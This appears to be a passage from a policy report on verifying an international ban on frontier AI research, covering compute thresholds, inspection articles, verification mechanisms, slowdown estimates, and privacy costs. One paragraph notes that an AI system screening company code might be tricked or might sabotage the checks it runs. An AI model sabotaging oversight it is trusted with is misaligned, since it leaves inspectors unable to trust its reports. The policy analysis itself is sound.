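Proving that an idea works at scale takes far more computing power than the first experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some improvements look modest in small models and become important only in large ones. Developers may therefore need a lot of computing power to recognise a breakthrough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until a developer has enough training compute to use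 them. If that were generally true, limits on chips would achieve most of what a research ban would. But some innovations help small models, and researchers could collect promising ideas in secret and test them at scale if the agreement collapsed.

### The draft agreement's limits on training

The draft by Scher and colleagues would limit both the size of a training run and the number of chips anyone can connect without inspection.

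| Activity | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a new model | 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Free |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| Connecting AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in a declared facility that inspectors monitor |

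Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, so nobody could quickly train a forbidden model on a cluster small enough to escape inspection. For runs between those two sizes, inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve in writing at the facility. They would check the code against a list of permitted methods, and an unfamiliar method would be a sign that someone had done forbidden research.

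However, about half of Barnett's innovations needed only eight H100s, half the threshold of 16. A small group could therefore break the research ban without breaking any limit on chips. In his 2025 talk, Scher described an earlier version that set the threshold at eight. A much lower threshold would catch more research, but would also subject many more universities, small companies and eventually individuals to inspection.

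### What Article IX requires

Article IX of the draft covers checks on research itself. Every country would have to assign a domestic agency to keep in contact with people working in fields close to the forbidden research so that they knew the rules, punish violations, and set up a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident.

An international body would develop further checks. Officials from the United States and China could interview researchers, with the researcher's own government watching to prevent misconduct. The body could keep track of where former AI researchers work and place auditors in companies whose permitted work resembles forbidden work. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for following scientists' careers: the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs, since a researcher with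 a good job has less reason to join a secret project.

Another article allows surprise inspections of suspicious sites. A country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours and could face up to 20 inspections a year. But the agreement's Executive Council would have to approve each one unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence services, which the draft explicitly allows, and would probably take the veto as a warning sign.

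### Twenty-eight ways to check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) goes well beyond Article IX and lists 28 verification mechanisms. It considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, a known company that mostly obeys the law, and a rogue researcher with few resources.

| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Secret projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; search warrants and inspections; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations |
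| Declared organisations (12) | Code review by AI; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip-design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; review of research plans; review before publication; training for researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in models' abilities; controlled workplaces |
| Declared chips (5) | Review of training methods; monitoring of what people use models for; review of training data; monitoring for forbidden experiments; chips that run only approved models |
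| Spread of dangerous tools (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; protecting existing algorithms and data |

Five of these, including training for researchers and all three in the last row, make violations less likely, which also gives other countries more confidence. They are not verification in the usual sense.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the most effective means of detecting secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families.

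Suppose each member of a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. A team of 200 would have an 87% chance of being exposed within the year, while a team of ten would have only about a 10% chance. The real chance could be much lower under a government that punishes informers harshly. The Soviet weapons programme stayed secret for years despite its huge size.

Companies that inspectors already know about are easier to inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and auditors could work inside AI companies in the same way. METR's staff at Anthropic already do something similar, but at the company's invitation.

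Inspectors could not read everything that a large company writes. Scher therefore suggests that an AI system screen the company's code, experiment records and research documents. The system would report only signs of forbidden research, so inspectors would not see trade secrets. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs. But inspectors would need to know that the system had received all the code, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was not sabotaging the checks itself.

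Checks on chips could reveal forbidden training. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange much more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one. Inspectors could slow the connections between groups of chips to make large training runs impractical, or repeat some of the declared work elsewhere to see whether the results match. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear facilities, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 400 sensors, including radiation sensors. Telling a forbidden experiment from a permitted one is harder. Scher says that many methods of checking chip use still need significant research.

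Inspectors could also review the code for every large training run to see whether it used a new method. Scher considers this especially valuable because a secret project might have enough chips to develop an idea but not enough to train a large model with it. The check would keep the idea off the largest computers but would not detect work done only on secret ones.

The last group of measures is meant to keep AI systems from doing the forbidden research. For example, a rule might limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the model to score badly on tests of AI research. Such a model would probably be a poor programming assistant, so customers would lose something too.

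### Few researchers, but perhaps many AI ones

Few people can advance frontier AI, which would help inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds may be critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Overall, Scher and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands of people matter for a research ban. Interviewing 20,000 people once a year would mean 80 interviews on each of 250 working days, which a fairly small agency could manage.

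This advantage would disappear if AI did most of the research. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any people, so it would have few potential whistleblowers and nobody important to interview. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. According to Scher, one compensation is that constant surveillance of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than constant surveillance of people.

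The timing of a ban that relies on watching people therefore matters a great deal. METR found that AI could not yet do the most important work alone, but OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If an agreement came after that, inspectors would have to monitor both how people use existing models and how they train new ones, on nearly all the world's relevant chips, to be confident that nobody was breaking the ban.

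### How much a leaky ban would slow progress

Even a ban that some people broke could slow research considerably. Most companies and researchers obey the law, and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to about 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls this estimate speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

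If progress is proportional to effort, cutting effort to 5% of its earlier level makes progress 20 times slower. But researchers often duplicate each other's work, an effect that economists call stepping on toes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in a model where doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. Similarly, removing half the researchers removes some duplicated work and less than half of the discoveries. If progress follows the square root of effort, the same cut to 5% makes progress only √20, or about 4.5, times slower.

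The table applies both rules to the earlier example. In that example, better methods cut the computation needed for a dangerous model 100-fold in a little over four years, bringing it down to the draft's limit.

| Effort that remains | Slowdown if proportional | Years to a 100-fold fall | Slowdown if square root | Years to a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 42 | 3.2 times | 13 |
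| 5% | 20 times | 84 | 4.5 times | 19 |
| 1% | 100 times | 419 | 10 times | 42 |

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. At 5% of the earlier effort, their training limit could stay unchanged for most of a century under the first rule, but would be too loose within 20 years under the second.

A little evidence supports something close to the square root. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses an estimate from the development of the chess program Stockfish, where a 1% increase in human effort sped up progress by about 0.4%. If the same relationship held under the ban, cutting effort to 5% of its earlier level would make progress only 3.3 times slower. But one chess program is weak evidence about AI as a whole.

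Progress could also be slower than these calculations suggest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that estimates of the returns to research come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so they may attribute to research some gains that depended on more chips. Under the agreement, the computing power available for training would stop growing. Researchers working in secret would also find it harder to learn from each other.

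AI assistance could undo much of the slowdown. If it made each remaining researcher ten times as productive, 5% of the researchers would do half the earlier work. Progress would then be two times slower under the proportional rule, and the 100-fold fall would take about eight years. Under the square-root rule, progress would be 1.4 times slower and the fall would take about six years.

### How quickly inspectors would have to find a violation

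Finding a violation is useful only if other countries still have time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a research pause agreed by a leading country and a rival six months behind. If the rival secretly resumed research at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up and could then overtake the leader. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. After two years, the rival could therefore catch up in less than six months, even though both countries had kept to the agreement until then.

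As the time to respond shrinks, each country needs better monitoring to deter the other from cheating. In Gan's example, after about 19 months, monitoring costs the countries more than the pause is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth starting. These durations depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. Gan also assumes the square-root rule for research computing power.

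Under the model, limiting chip production during a pause would make the time to respond shrink more slowly, which gives governments a reason to do it. Cheaper monitoring would also help, so research on ways to check chips could make an agreement last longer.

A country might also leave openly because an outsider was catching up. Finke recommends a four-month notice period, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. Members would then be free to respond by the time the outsider had built one.

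### The cost to privacy and free inquiry

Many of these checks would be intrusive. Researchers in high-risk companies might have to work on monitored computers in secure rooms without their own phones. Officials might question them every year and keep track of where they worked, even after they had left the field.

Scher includes lie detection on his list, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Suppose 20 of 20,000 researchers are breaking the ban, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 16 guilty people and 999 innocent ones. Scher suggests that a weak signal could still prompt further investigation, but in this example about 98% of those investigated would be innocent.

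Computer scientists often share their code while a project is still under way, but under Scher's proposals, researchers in high-risk areas would register their plans in advance and submit their results for review before publishing them. Reviewers would have to predict what an idea might lead to, which is difficult even for experts. A cautious researcher might therefore avoid a whole subject, including its permitted parts, and nobody would know which discoveries had been lost.

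The main American precedent is atomic secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it. People call this the "born secret" doctrine. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule, so it remains unclear whether the doctrine is constitutional.

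In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) say that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published. American courts are very reluctant to allow such bans. Mark and Scher still treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for how an agency could run a classification system, and think Congress would have to authorise it.

Nuclear secrecy began with knowledge that governments already largely controlled, while the methods behind modern AI are taught in universities around the world. Cryptography may be closer to AI, because ordinary businesses needed it too. The US government restricted it as a military technology until 1996. A case from that period, Bernstein v. United States, gave some support to the idea that computer code is protected speech. Neither that case nor the one about *The Progressive* set a nationally binding precedent.

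Scher warns that government officials could also abuse the checks to carry out political repression, suppress legitimate research or steal secrets. He suggests safeguards, such as requiring an international judge to approve searches and using software to hide everything inspectors do not need to see.

Some safeguards for researchers would make the checks less effective. If officials from a researcher's own government sit in on an interview, they can protect the researcher from mistreatment by foreign inspectors. But a researcher who knows about a secret government project is unlikely to reveal it in front of them. A confidential channel for whistleblowers avoids this problem and intrudes on far fewer people, but it works only if someone inside the project is willing to risk reporting it.
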